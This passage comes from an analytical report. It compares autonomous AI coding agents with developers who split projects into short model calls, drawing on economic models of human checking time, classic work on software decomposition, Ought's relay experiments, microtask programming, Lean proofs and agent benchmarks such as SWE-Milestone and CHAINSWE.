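The company has not solved the problem Yan described, and still lists as an open question how an agent that discovers something can make the others change their work. If the agent building the web page notices the two editions of *Middlemarch*, that information has to reach the agent building the table. With bounded calls, it gets there only if the developer recognises that it matters.

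Another of Cognition's experiments offers some support for Gwern. The company put a fast but weaker model, SWE-1.5, in charge of the work and let it consult a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This saved time and money, but ZenML reports that the weaker model limited the quality of the results because it was poor at choosing when to ask for help and what to ask. It did better when it shared its whole history and asked a broad question, such as what to do next, than when it asked a narrow one. Developers who write bounded calls for code they don't know well may have the same difficulty, since they must also decide what to ask. But two strong models from different companies did better on tricky problems when Cognition paired them in this way.

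### Does better AI make the structure obsolete?

Some developers think all of this structure is temporary. They argue that people divide up a job to make up for a weakness in the model, and that the divisions only get in the way once a newer model no longer has that weakness. Browser Use, whose software lets models operate web browsers, threw away its first version, a conventional agent framework. Its developers now start by giving the model as much freedom as possible and add restrictions where tests show they are needed. They say 99% of the work is in the model, though this is more a slogan than a measurement. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) similarly predicts that systems using elaborate prompts to make several models cooperate will give way to models trained to cooperate.

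Cognition uses strong models and still gains from dividing the work, so its code reviewer is a good test of the claim. One agent, Devin, writes a change to a program, and a separate agent reviews it without seeing the instructions or Devin's history. The reviewer starts from the changed lines and reads whatever other code it needs. ZenML reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each change, even though Devin had treated the code as ready for review, and that about 58% of the bugs are severe.

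Cognition gives two explanations. The reviewer's context is short, and models tend to reason less well as their context grows. The reviewer also has no instructions to defer to, so it can object to something the user asked for, such as an insecure way of storing data. Better models might reduce the first advantage, but the second would remain. The figures come from a company that sells the product. They don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, or whether the first agent would have found the bugs the reviewer caught if told to recheck its own work.

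A developer using bounded calls could copy Cognition's reviewer by pasting the finished code into a fresh call and asking it to find faults. But Cognition's system also relies on the agent that still has the full history to sort the reviewer's findings and discard those that contradict the user's instructions or go beyond the task. With bounded calls, the developer would have to do this sorting.

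Cognition also still supports fixed sequences for jobs with a regular shape, such as many similar pieces followed by a step that combines them. For these jobs, its *Advanced mode* tells users to ask Devin for a "dynamic workflow", in which a script coordinates the work, keeps a record, and can resume after an interruption. A stronger model might write a better script, but there is no obvious reason to drop the script when the same operation has to run on 300 files.

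## The case that the human supplies the difference

On a third view, a split project can turn out as well as an agent's, but only because a person does the planning, specifying and assembling that the agent would have done. A developer can make up for much of what bounded calls lack, for example by carrying the *Middlemarch* discovery from the web page back to the table, which an agent does as part of its run. If this view is right, equal results would be weak evidence about what the calls can do without that person.

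Comparisons between models and people often leave out the work people do to supervise and use a model's output. SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* describes GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported that models could do some tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but warned that these figures exclude human oversight, iteration and the work of fitting the result into a real workplace.

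In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate skill at carrying out a task from judgment, the ability to recognise what is worth starting or improving. They assume that AI tools replace skill and may or may not make judgment more valuable. In the wish list example, writing the server code takes skill, and realising that members think of two editions as one book takes judgment.

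Two economic theories help work out what the person's share of the work costs and how much depends on it. Both are about firms that use AI in general, so applying them to bounded calls takes some interpretation.

### Human time in a chain of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat a job as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. In what the economists call a chain, the person gives AI several steps in a row and checks only the final output. For example, AI might find the data, run the analysis and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report.

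Suppose that prompting the AI and checking the final output takes a person time *t*, and that the AI gets step *i* right with probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. The person repeats the whole chain until the output is right, so the expected human time for *n* steps is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

The theory assumes that failures are independent, that the person always recognises a bad result, that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, and that running the AI costs nothing.

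The main result is that a chain of AI steps can save time even when it includes steps that would be faster by hand on their own. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps that take 25, 6 and 8 minutes by hand (the units are arbitrary). Prompting the AI and checking its output take 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes, and the AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is handled separately, the first two are faster by hand, and the job takes 35.4 minutes on average. A chain of all three succeeds about one time in four, but each attempt takes only four minutes of human time, so the job takes 15.6 minutes on average.

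Most of the time saved comes from skipping the 25-minute check of the first step. This works only if a four-minute check of the final output reveals a mistake in that step. If the final check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would take more time than handling the steps separately. A developer can click through the finished wish list in a few minutes, but will see the editions problem only if they happen to try a book that has two editions.

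On this theory, human time depends on how often the person checks, not on whether the AI remembers earlier steps. A script that passes results from one bounded call to the next takes no more human time than an equally reliable agent. The developer who checks every call is using chains one step long. If all the steps are alike, the formula implies that human time is lowest when the person checks about every 1/(1 − *q*) steps, which is every ten steps at 90% reliability per step and every hundred at 99%. Chains that long fail almost two-thirds of the time, which is tolerable only because the only loss the theory counts from a failed run is the time to prompt and check it.

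The theory predicts that chains will lengthen as AI improves, sometimes abruptly. In an example with one easy step and one hard step, the firm uses no AI until the AI's success rate on the easy step reaches 50%. The firm then hands over only the easy step until that rate reaches about 92%. At that point it hands over both steps, even though the AI still fails at the hard one about 60% of the time.

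So far, chains are short. Demirer and colleagues found an average chain of 1.45 steps in data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to lists of the tasks in US occupations, and 1.16 steps in a catalogue of business processes. Both averages are higher than chance would produce. However, the researchers count neighbouring AI steps as a chain whether or not anyone checked between them, so some of these chains may be separate calls.

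The theory also includes the effort of passing work from one person to another. This effort is low at natural breaks, such as a finished design or an agreed specification, and higher partway through a piece of work, where the next person has to reconstruct the context. By analogy, a developer should spend less time on ten calls that each end with a finished part than on ten that each leave a part unfinished.

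### When one weak part spoils the rest

The other theory is named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 as a model for production in which every part has to work. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Its model multiplies the qualities of all the tasks in a job, so halving the quality of one task halves the value of the whole. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks.

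As aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains, the quality of a task done by hand is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality for a fixed price and takes none of the worker's time. The worker can then concentrate on fewer tasks and do each of them better. If machines take over *k* of *n* tasks, output rises when

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta_0}>\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

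where θ is the quality of the machine's work and θ<sub>0</sub> is the quality the worker achieved on each task before. Handing over five of ten tasks raises output if the machine's work is more than half as good as the worker's was, because the worker now has twice as long for each of the other five. Handing over nine requires work at least 77% as good.

With bounded calls, delegation does take the worker's time. If delegating a task took 40% as long as doing it, the threshold for handing over five of ten tasks would rise from 50% to about 63%. The theory's assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality is also generous, since a developer who spends twice as long on a specification is unlikely to make it twice as good.

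Still, multiplication captures how much the human's specification and the model's code depend on each other in a split project. Flawless server code is worth little if the specification called for saving the wrong data, and a good specification is worth more when the calls are better at writing code. A trial of bounded calls in which experts write the specifications therefore partly measures the experts' skill.

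Gans and Goldfarb predict that firms will automate tasks in bundles, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. They also predict that workers' income can rise while some tasks still need a person. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. As aleximas points out, an employer has the most to gain from automating the last human task, because only then can it do without the worker. Once a developer only plans, specifies and assembles, the employer has a strong reason to buy an agent that does those tasks too.

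### A 40-hour project

The human time for a project built with bounded calls is roughly

$$H = P + N\,(s+c+m)$$

where *P* is the time spent planning, *N* is the number of subtasks, and *s*, *c* and *m* are the times to specify, check and merge each one.

Suppose a project would take a person 40 hours by hand, and delegating each piece of it to a model takes four minutes of that person's time. All figures here are illustrative. If each piece would take ten minutes by hand, there are 240 pieces, and delegating them takes 16 hours, or 20 with four hours of planning. If each piece would take two minutes by hand, there are 1,200 pieces, and delegating them takes 80 hours, twice as long as doing the whole project by hand. Without planning time, the break-even point is a piece that would take four minutes by hand.

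Longer outputs take longer to check, so a flat four minutes per piece is too simple. Suppose each piece takes two minutes to specify and merge, plus 12 seconds of checking for every minute of work it replaces. Ten-minute pieces still take four minutes of human time each, but the totals for other lengths change.

| Length of a piece by hand | Number of pieces | Human hours at a flat 4 minutes each | Human hours if checking grows with length |
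|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 80 | 48 |
| 4 minutes | 600 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 minutes | 240 | 16 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 60 minutes | 40 | 2.7 | 9.3 |

Splitting the work into two-minute pieces still takes longer than doing it by hand. Larger pieces save less time than the flat rate implies, because checking alone takes eight hours regardless of their size.

Some calls will also fail. In the cost formula of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who catches a mistake redoes the task by hand. If the worker had to redo one in five of the ten-minute pieces, that would add eight hours and bring the total to 24.

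The developer may also become slower at the remaining work. In Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines someone who spends half their time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code and the person debugs this unfamiliar code at half the speed, the AI saves no time. In the 40-hour project, debugging would take 40 hours instead of 20.

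Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* concludes more broadly that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group adds little output, because people keep doing some of those tasks by hand to stay productive at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. This favours an agent that writes and debugs code over model calls that only write it.

### The same project with an agent

Suppose an agent needs an hour of briefing and three hours of review. A successful run then takes four human hours, compared with 16 for ten-minute calls. Now suppose that half the runs fail, and that the review always reveals the failure. The cost depends on what the developer does next:

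| After a failed run, the developer | Average human hours |
|---|---|
| Briefs and reviews new runs until one succeeds | 8 |
| Switches to ten-minute calls | 12 |
| Does the project by hand | 24 |

The eight-hour figure assumes that each run has an independent 50% chance of success. GPT-5, however, failed every time on a third of METR's tasks. If success varied across projects in the same way, a developer who kept starting new runs would never finish a third of them. Switching to calls after one failure would still take 12 hours on average, and trying the agent a second time before switching would take about 12.7 hours.

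The agent also looks better partly because the developer checks its work less closely. Three hours of review for a 40-hour project is four and a half minutes for each hour of work replaced. Under the assumptions behind the table's last column, the ten-minute calls get 12 minutes. At that rate, reviewing the agent's work would take eight hours, and a successful run would require nine human hours. If half the runs failed, the average would be 18 human hours per success, about the same as bounded calls with two hours of planning. The average would be lower if the developer could stop a review as soon as they found a serious fault.

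Commercial pressure may instead lead to less checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of human verification, firms have a growing incentive to use unverified work, and hidden risks build up. The change could be sudden. According to *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a small improvement in the AI or a small change in a worker's ability can be enough to move the worker from checking delegated work to delegating without checking.

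In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) consider an economy in which AI may advise people but may not work on its own. They assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. The restriction makes output strictly lower, because there are too few people to use all the computing power. The least knowledgeable people gain more from AI that only advises, since it helps them without competing for their work, while the most knowledgeable gain more from autonomous AI.

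A rule that allowed only bounded calls would be less strict than limiting AI to advice, because a bounded call can also do a whole piece of work. But if a person had to check every call, human time would still limit how much work got done. The theory also leaves out the damage an agent might do, and preventing that damage is the main reason people propose such a rule.

### What would refute this view

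A direct test would give the same projects to agents and to developers using bounded calls, record all human time spent, and keep the checking equally thorough for both. If the developers matched the agents' results with about the same human time, the view would be wrong. It would also be weakened if breakdowns written by a model, or by people who knew little about a project, worked as well as an expert's.

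The view would also be wrong if experts with unlimited time to plan and specify the work still couldn't get short model calls to match the agent. That would mean splitting the work loses something a person can't supply.

Extra human hours alone wouldn't confirm that the human supplies the difference, because a developer might spend many of them on work a script could do, such as copying files and starting calls. Running the agent with and without the expert's breakdown of the task would be more informative. If the short calls depended heavily on that breakdown but the agent did just as well without it, the agent was probably doing the equivalent planning itself.

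## How far engineering and research work can be split

Even an expert with unlimited time can divide a project only where its structure allows. Researchers in management and software engineering studied where best to divide work long before language models existed, and most of their conclusions also apply to bounded calls.

### Good and bad places to cut

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. An engineer studying one room can ignore the others over a short period, and over a longer period needs only the average temperature of each.

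Simon illustrated the benefit with two imaginary watchmakers, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so a phone call destroys only the unit in hand. If the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a part is added, Tempus has to place about 2.3 million parts for every finished watch, while Hora has to place about 1,200, counting each unit joined as a part. But Hora would have no advantage if the watch held together only once it was complete.

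David Parnas's "On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules" (1972) shows that the same program can be divided well or badly. Its example program takes lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. The obvious division has one module for each step: reading, shifting, sorting and printing. Most of those modules depend on how the program stores the lines, so changing the storage means rewriting most of the program. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others. Only one module deals with storage, so a programmer can change how the lines are stored without changing the other modules.

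The wish list is divided into table, server code and page, much like Parnas's first version. All three pieces rely on the assumption that an edition number identifies a book. If a single function decided which editions count as the same book, the developer could fix the *Middlemarch* problem by changing that function. But the developer would have to suspect beforehand that this decision might change, and nobody at the library did.

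Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that some work can't be divided the way a harvest can. Adding more women doesn't shorten a pregnancy, for example. He thought much software work was like pregnancy in this respect because debugging is sequential. Other work can be divided, but the workers need training and have to talk to one another, and *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

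Bounded calls don't exchange information with one another, so somebody has to notice when two pieces conflict, and any two may. Ten pieces form 45 pairs, and the 240 ten-minute pieces of a 40-hour project form 28,680. No developer could check them all, so splitting a project that finely is practical only if the two pieces in nearly every pair are unrelated. This is near-decomposability again, and Parnas's method is a way to design software that has more of it.

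### Many pieces or a deep chain

How hard a project is to split depends less on the number of pieces than on how they depend on each other. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) contrast a hundred renames in a program with a migration that changes a database schema, then the storage code, then the server's interface, then the client that uses it. The renames involve more work, but none depends on another, while the migration may have only four stages that each build on the last. Peng and colleagues propose recording how many separately verifiable stages any long task requires and how many of them lie on the longest chain of dependencies.

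If each call is right 99% of the time, the chance of getting all the renames right is 37%, compared with 96% for all four stages of the migration. But a wrong rename can be fixed with one more call, while a mistake in the schema may mean redoing everything after it. The renames can also run at the same time and finish in about a minute. The migration takes at least as long as four calls in a row, plus any checking between them.

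The renames probably also take less human work than the migration. The developer can write one specification for all the renames and have a script fill in the names, but each stage of the migration needs its own specification, which may depend on the previous result. A formula that assigned the same human time to every piece would estimate 25 times as much work for the renames as for the migration.

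An agent can turn shallow work into deep work because, as Peng and colleagues note, otherwise independent repetitive tasks can become dependent when they share a context. If an agent does a hundred renames in one session, a mistake in the thirtieth stays in the history that the model reads before the thirty-first. A hundred bounded calls avoid this problem. For wide, shallow jobs, they may be more reliable than a single agent as well as cheaper, though an agent could also write a script and make all the renames with one command.

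Both numbers depend on where someone draws the boundaries and what counts as finishing a stage, rather than on the task alone. Depth is also different from difficulty. A deep migration may have a clear plan and a good test after every stage, while a set of independent repairs may have failures that are hard to diagnose. METR's time horizon doesn't distinguish these cases, since a hundred short repairs and one long migration can take a person the same number of hours. METR excludes the most trivially divisible jobs, but the remaining tasks can still vary greatly in depth.

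### People working in ten-minute turns

Researchers have tested splitting work into small pieces more directly with people than with models. Ought, the nonprofit that studied factored cognition, used people as stand-ins for future AI systems. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a plan to gradually automate the participants' work.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment, run from September to November 2018, in which teams of programmers took turns working on mathematical puzzles. A typical puzzle asks for the smallest cube whose digits, in different orders, make exactly five cubes. Each player had ten minutes before handing over notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The paper reports that the teams solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. This appears to be the experiment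 Wentworth criticised, although his informant remembered turns of about five minutes.

One player later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything others had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

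A model would lose far less time at each handover, but somebody would still have to identify the prime test as the next job. The organisers drew few conclusions about factored cognition because they couldn't tell whether the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software had made the relay so hard.

Ought also had people answer questions by splitting them into smaller questions. Each question came with a time budget, which a participant could spend on it or pass down to subquestions, and a limit on how many characters could go in and out (Ought, 2018). At first a person decided which question needed attention next, but this was harder than Ought had expected, so it automated the scheduling. A developer who runs bounded calls by hand also has to decide which call to run next.

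By late 2019, Ought had shifted from splitting the work to splitting the evaluation of an expert's work. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, made a claim about it, and built an argument from subclaims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations against the claim. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim and its quotations. The claim passed only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid.

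Ought tested the method on 49 claims, 24 of them true. The two-level arguments took about 32 judgments each. With the best settings, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly, accepting one false claim and rejecting 14 true ones. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. However, Ought chose the best settings after seeing the results, and accuracy was as low as 55% with other settings it reported. By design, the expert who had read the whole page was at least 90% sure of each answer, so splitting the evaluation took much more labour and gave less reliable verdicts.

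Many of the errors arose because the evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could easily describe teenagers. The rest of the review suggests that the characters are in their twenties (one is a college graduate), but no short quotation corrects that impression. The review is not what Simon called "nearly decomposable", because a reader needs sentences from across the page to understand two words. Ought thought larger arguments might help, but its data didn't show whether two levels were better than one.

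### Programming in microtasks

Programming has produced better results. *Microtask programming* divides coding into jobs that someone new to the project can do in a few minutes. In an early system called Collabode, one programmer described each job in prose. According to *Microtask Programming*, by LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, that programmer spent a lot of time answering questions and evaluating contributions, and subtle bugs were hard to find by reading the code. A developer who writes bounded calls by hand is in much the same position.

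LaToza and colleagues built CrowdCode, a system in which ordinary code creates the jobs. It gives a worker one function or test and ten minutes to work on it. When a function looks complete, the system runs its tests and creates a debugging job for any failure. They argue that nobody could list all these jobs at the start, because a job to make a function pass a test depends on the function and the test, which may not exist yet.

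In their trial, 14 developers split into two groups, and each spent five hours on the core of a simple drawing program. The researchers specified four functions and the types of data they use. Developers submitted 1,008 microtasks, and the median time for every type of microtask was under five minutes. Neither group finished, and the researchers had to edit or add lines amounting to about 6% of one group's code and 37% of the other's to make the programs pass a separate set of tests.

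The overhead was large. Developers spent 44 hours on submitted jobs, 37% of it on reviewing, and produced 490 lines of program code and 2,920 lines of tests. Many tests were redundant, partly because the developers who listed the cases to test didn't have to write the tests. Other tests followed a different reading of a function's description from its author's. LaToza and colleagues recorded 12 misreadings that workers flagged, and some conflicts surfaced only when a test failed.

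Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, compared microtasking with ordinary programming. They asked 14 developers to work alone on the server code for an online shop and put another 14 into two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes, and crowd members had up to 15 minutes for each microtask. Hidden tests covered 39 behaviours that the finished code should have. On average, a crowd got 29.5 of them right, compared with 5.3 for a lone developer.

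Seven people therefore did about 5.6 times as much as one. Aghayi and LaToza report a 25% loss in output per person, though it works out closer to 20% from the totals. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced the code rated the two about equal in quality. Microtask workers finished their first job in 44 minutes, compared with 164 for the lone developers, but their job was about seven lines of code instead of 51.

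A loss of a fifth or a quarter is small for such fine splitting. The comparison was imperfect in both directions, because the lone developers worked over a remote connection that may have slowed them down and the crowd had to learn an unfamiliar system. The crowd also discarded much of its work, with only 54% of the code it first submitted still there at the end.

More importantly, the experimenters had already divided the shop's server into nine functions and written detailed descriptions of them, and they didn't count that time. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito, Iimura, Aghayi and LaToza, 2020) gives a rough idea of how long such preparation takes. In the industrial project it describes, two people spent two weeks analysing requirements and preparing the design before six workers built a web application in four weeks. If everyone worked full time, that is one hour of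 preparation for every six of implementation. The shop experiment therefore supports splitting the writing of functions after somebody has designed them. It provides little evidence about splitting the design, or about changing an old program whose functions already depend on one another.

### Lemmas with exact statements

Formal mathematics comes closest to being a subject whose pieces fit together automatically, which is consistent with Wentworth's greater optimism about splitting it. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step. Large Lean projects often start with a *blueprint*, a human-readable outline that divides a proof into lemmas and shows which depend on which. Once someone has written a lemma's statement in Lean, anyone can work on its proof, and Lean will accept only a valid one.

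An exact statement also removes much of the delay in a long chain of dependent steps. Mathematicians can mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" and use the lemma as though they had proved it. Someone can then work on the last lemma in a chain before anyone has proved the first. Software developers do something similar when they agree on the format of a server's replies and then build the server and the page in parallel, though the format alone doesn't specify what should happen when a user presses the wish-list button a second time.

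Lean doesn't check whether a statement is the right one. A definition can be subtly wrong, or a lemma can be valid but useless for the next step. If a lemma turns out to be false, someone has to restate it and repair every proof that relied on it. People or models still have to find these mistakes in how the work was split.

People and an AI agent divided the work of proving the strong prime number theorem in Lean. The theorem estimates how many primes there are below a given number, with a tight bound on the error. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich started the project in January 2024. People had made partial progress when the company Math Inc. used its AI agent, Gauss, to finish the proof in 2025. Math Inc. reported that Gauss took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Lean. Gauss wrote the formal proofs, which would have been the slowest part for people, working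 from an outline that human mathematicians supplied in ordinary mathematical language and with their expert guidance.

The Gauss project is good evidence that AI can do a great deal of work from a human's breakdown of a task, but Gauss is an agent, so it could try a proof, read Lean's error message and try again. A script could pass the same error messages to short model calls, and Lean would reject every wrong attempt without taking any human time. This might do nearly as well for separate lemmas, but the project didn't test it.

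AI systems have also proved theorems without a human blueprint. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People gave some feedback after a first attempt but didn't divide the proof into lemmas, and Lean verified the result. The proof was far smaller than the prime number project, though AI systems went on to prove much better-known results during the year. The machine-written proofs still contain lemmas because the systems split the work themselves, so even where splitting works best, a person doesn't always have to do it.

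### How small the pieces should be

The time-horizon curve gives a rough way to ask whether smaller pieces improve the odds. Suppose a job would take a person *t* hours and someone cuts it into *n* equal pieces. If success on each piece follows the curve, mistakes are independent and nobody checks anything in between, the chance that every piece is right is

$$P_n=\left(\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{t}{nh}\right)^{b}}\right)^{n}$$

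where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. Here is a five-hour job for a model with an eight-hour horizon:

| Steepness *b* | Whole job in one attempt | Each half-hour piece | All ten pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 87% | 26% |
| 1 | 62% | 94% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 98% | 86% |

Splitting helps only if the curve is steep enough, and with *b* = 1 it always hurts slightly. For leading models released in 2025, METR's 80% horizons were about a quarter to a tenth of the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* of 1 to 0.6. On those figures, a person who only splits a job and joins the results should expect to do worse than an agent.

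However, the curve is an average over many tasks, and it is shallow partly because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Success on a single project might fall much more steeply as the pieces get longer, and splitting would then help more than the average suggests.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data is relevant to the smallest pieces of a split task. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated how difficulty changes with the time a task takes a human, without assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty was flat between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily on either side of that range. They conclude that progress from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

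Nguyen and Fithian's result suggests that splitting work into pieces shorter than half an hour gains little, though they didn't study splitting. If a half-hour piece succeeds 94% of the time and a three-minute piece is no easier, then replacing the half-hour piece with ten three-minute pieces reduces the chance of success to 55%. Above half an hour, shorter tasks are easier, so splitting a five-hour job gains more.

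This inference has two weaknesses. METR's three-minute tasks are complete tasks rather than pieces of longer ones, and a piece may be easier because a person has already decided what it should do. The flat stretch also appears mainly in models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

Current models can do most well-specified two-minute and half-hour tasks, so a developer's choice between them depends mostly on how much human time each size requires. Splitting a 40-hour project into two-minute pieces takes more than four times as much human work as splitting it into half-hour pieces, based on the earlier figures. Smaller pieces make sense where the developer can't judge a longer output, or where a computer can check each piece without human work, as Lean does with proofs.

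Repeated failure is another reason to split a piece further. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A developer whose half-hour piece has failed twice may therefore do better to split it than to run it a third time. The developer then makes a finer breakdown only where the model gets stuck, and doesn't have to guess in advance where that will be.

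## Whether starting each step from checked work raises success

When a developer checks each result before pasting it into the next call, that call starts from sound work. An agent working through a whole project builds on its own earlier output, including mistakes it hasn't found. Researchers have tried to measure how much this difference matters by running agents on the same steps twice, once from correct earlier work and once from the agent's own.

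### Predicting a long run from its parts

Success usually falls as tasks get longer because there are more chances to fail, so a low success rate on a long task doesn't show that the length itself causes trouble. Peng and colleagues propose a way to separate the two. Researchers run an agent on each stage of a task separately, multiply the success rates, and compare the product with how often the same agent completes the whole task. The *horizon residual* is the logarithm of the ratio:

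$$\Gamma_H=\ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}},\qquad P_{\text{expected}}=q_1q_2\cdots q_n$$

Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's success rate on stage *i* when it starts from a prepared state in which the earlier stages are complete.

In the paper's example, an agent has to make four independent repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. The predicted success rate for all four is therefore 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the full run succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero would mean that the ordinary accumulation of errors explains the whole decline. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it can go back and fix an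 earlier mistake.

Checking each repair before starting the next, and retrying it if it failed, could raise that 41%. With a perfect check and one independent retry per repair, all four repairs would succeed 85% of the time. The residual does not include this gain.

It also doesn't show why the full run did worse. The agent's earlier edits may have damaged the program, a long history may have distracted the model, or the agent may have stopped running tests. Comparing success rates stage by stage narrows this down a little. In a hypothetical example from Peng and colleagues, four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 to the residual. The 0.6 would mean that success on the third repair fell from 80% to about 44% in the full run. But the cause could still be an edit from the first repair that did no harm until the third.

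The result also depends on how researchers divide the task. For example, a prepared starting point may reveal where a bug is, which the agent would have to find for itself in a full run. An agent may also complete one stage in a valid way that doesn't fit a later stage prepared from someone else's solution. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable setups could give residuals with opposite signs, and recommend drawing a conclusion only if the sign stays the same across setups.

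Measuring the residual precisely takes many runs. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 full runs, the approximate formula gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2.3 for the example, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from a factor of 1.7 to 10. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the full runs, because only five of the 50 would succeed.

Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out the whole procedure, but two coding benchmarks include its central comparison, between starting from correct work and starting from the agent's own work.

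### Ninety-eight milestones

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a coherent piece of development, such as a new feature, and the milestones change 27 files on average. When an agent attempts a milestone in isolation, it starts from a version of the project containing the real developers' earlier work. In the continuous test, the agent keeps building on its own code, and a scheduler releases each milestone once the agent has submitted that milestone's prerequisites.

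Agents scored above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score on continuous tasks was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Multiplying these scores wouldn't give a valid prediction for the full run, because they aren't success rates. Each score is the harmonic mean of *recall*, the share of the required new behaviour that the agent got working, and *precision*, roughly the share of the tests it affected that it fixed rather than broke. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so an agent that makes all ten new tests pass but breaks 30 old ones would score about 42%. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones, so a single mistake in shared code can lower the score sharply.

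Deng and colleagues also report a stricter measure, how often agents passed every test for a milestone. Gemini 3 Pro had the best continuous result, 13.37%. Most of the milestones agents completed came early and had few prerequisites.

Recall kept growing fairly steadily through the sequence while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features, but they kept breaking old ones, and one early mistake could make tests fail at many later milestones. Rerunning the old tests between milestones would catch some of this damage, and a script or the agent itself could do this without using any human time. Deng and colleagues found the worst scores among agents that repeatedly edited the same files and rarely ran tests, although this is only a correlation.

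Agents continuing in the same codebase typically took up to 17% fewer turns during the first half of the sequence than on the same milestones in isolation, because they had already explored the code. This saving disappeared later as errors accumulated. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

### Three bugs in a row

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured plain success rates in *CHAINSWE*, so their results are easier to interpret. They arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, 97 of which contain three bugs. The bugs in a chain follow one another in the project's history, and their fixes change overlapping code. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted every chain with three ways of managing their context.

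The agents solved 58.9% of the bugs on average when each bug started from the real developers' fixes for the earlier ones, and 36.5% when it started from the agents' own earlier fixes, right or wrong. Letting the agents also keep the conversation from the earlier bugs raised the second figure only to 36.9%. Accuracy was lower with the agents' own fixes in all 21 combinations of model and context management.

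The following averages for the seven models cover the three-bug chains:

| Each bug starts from | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' earlier fixes | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes and conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% |

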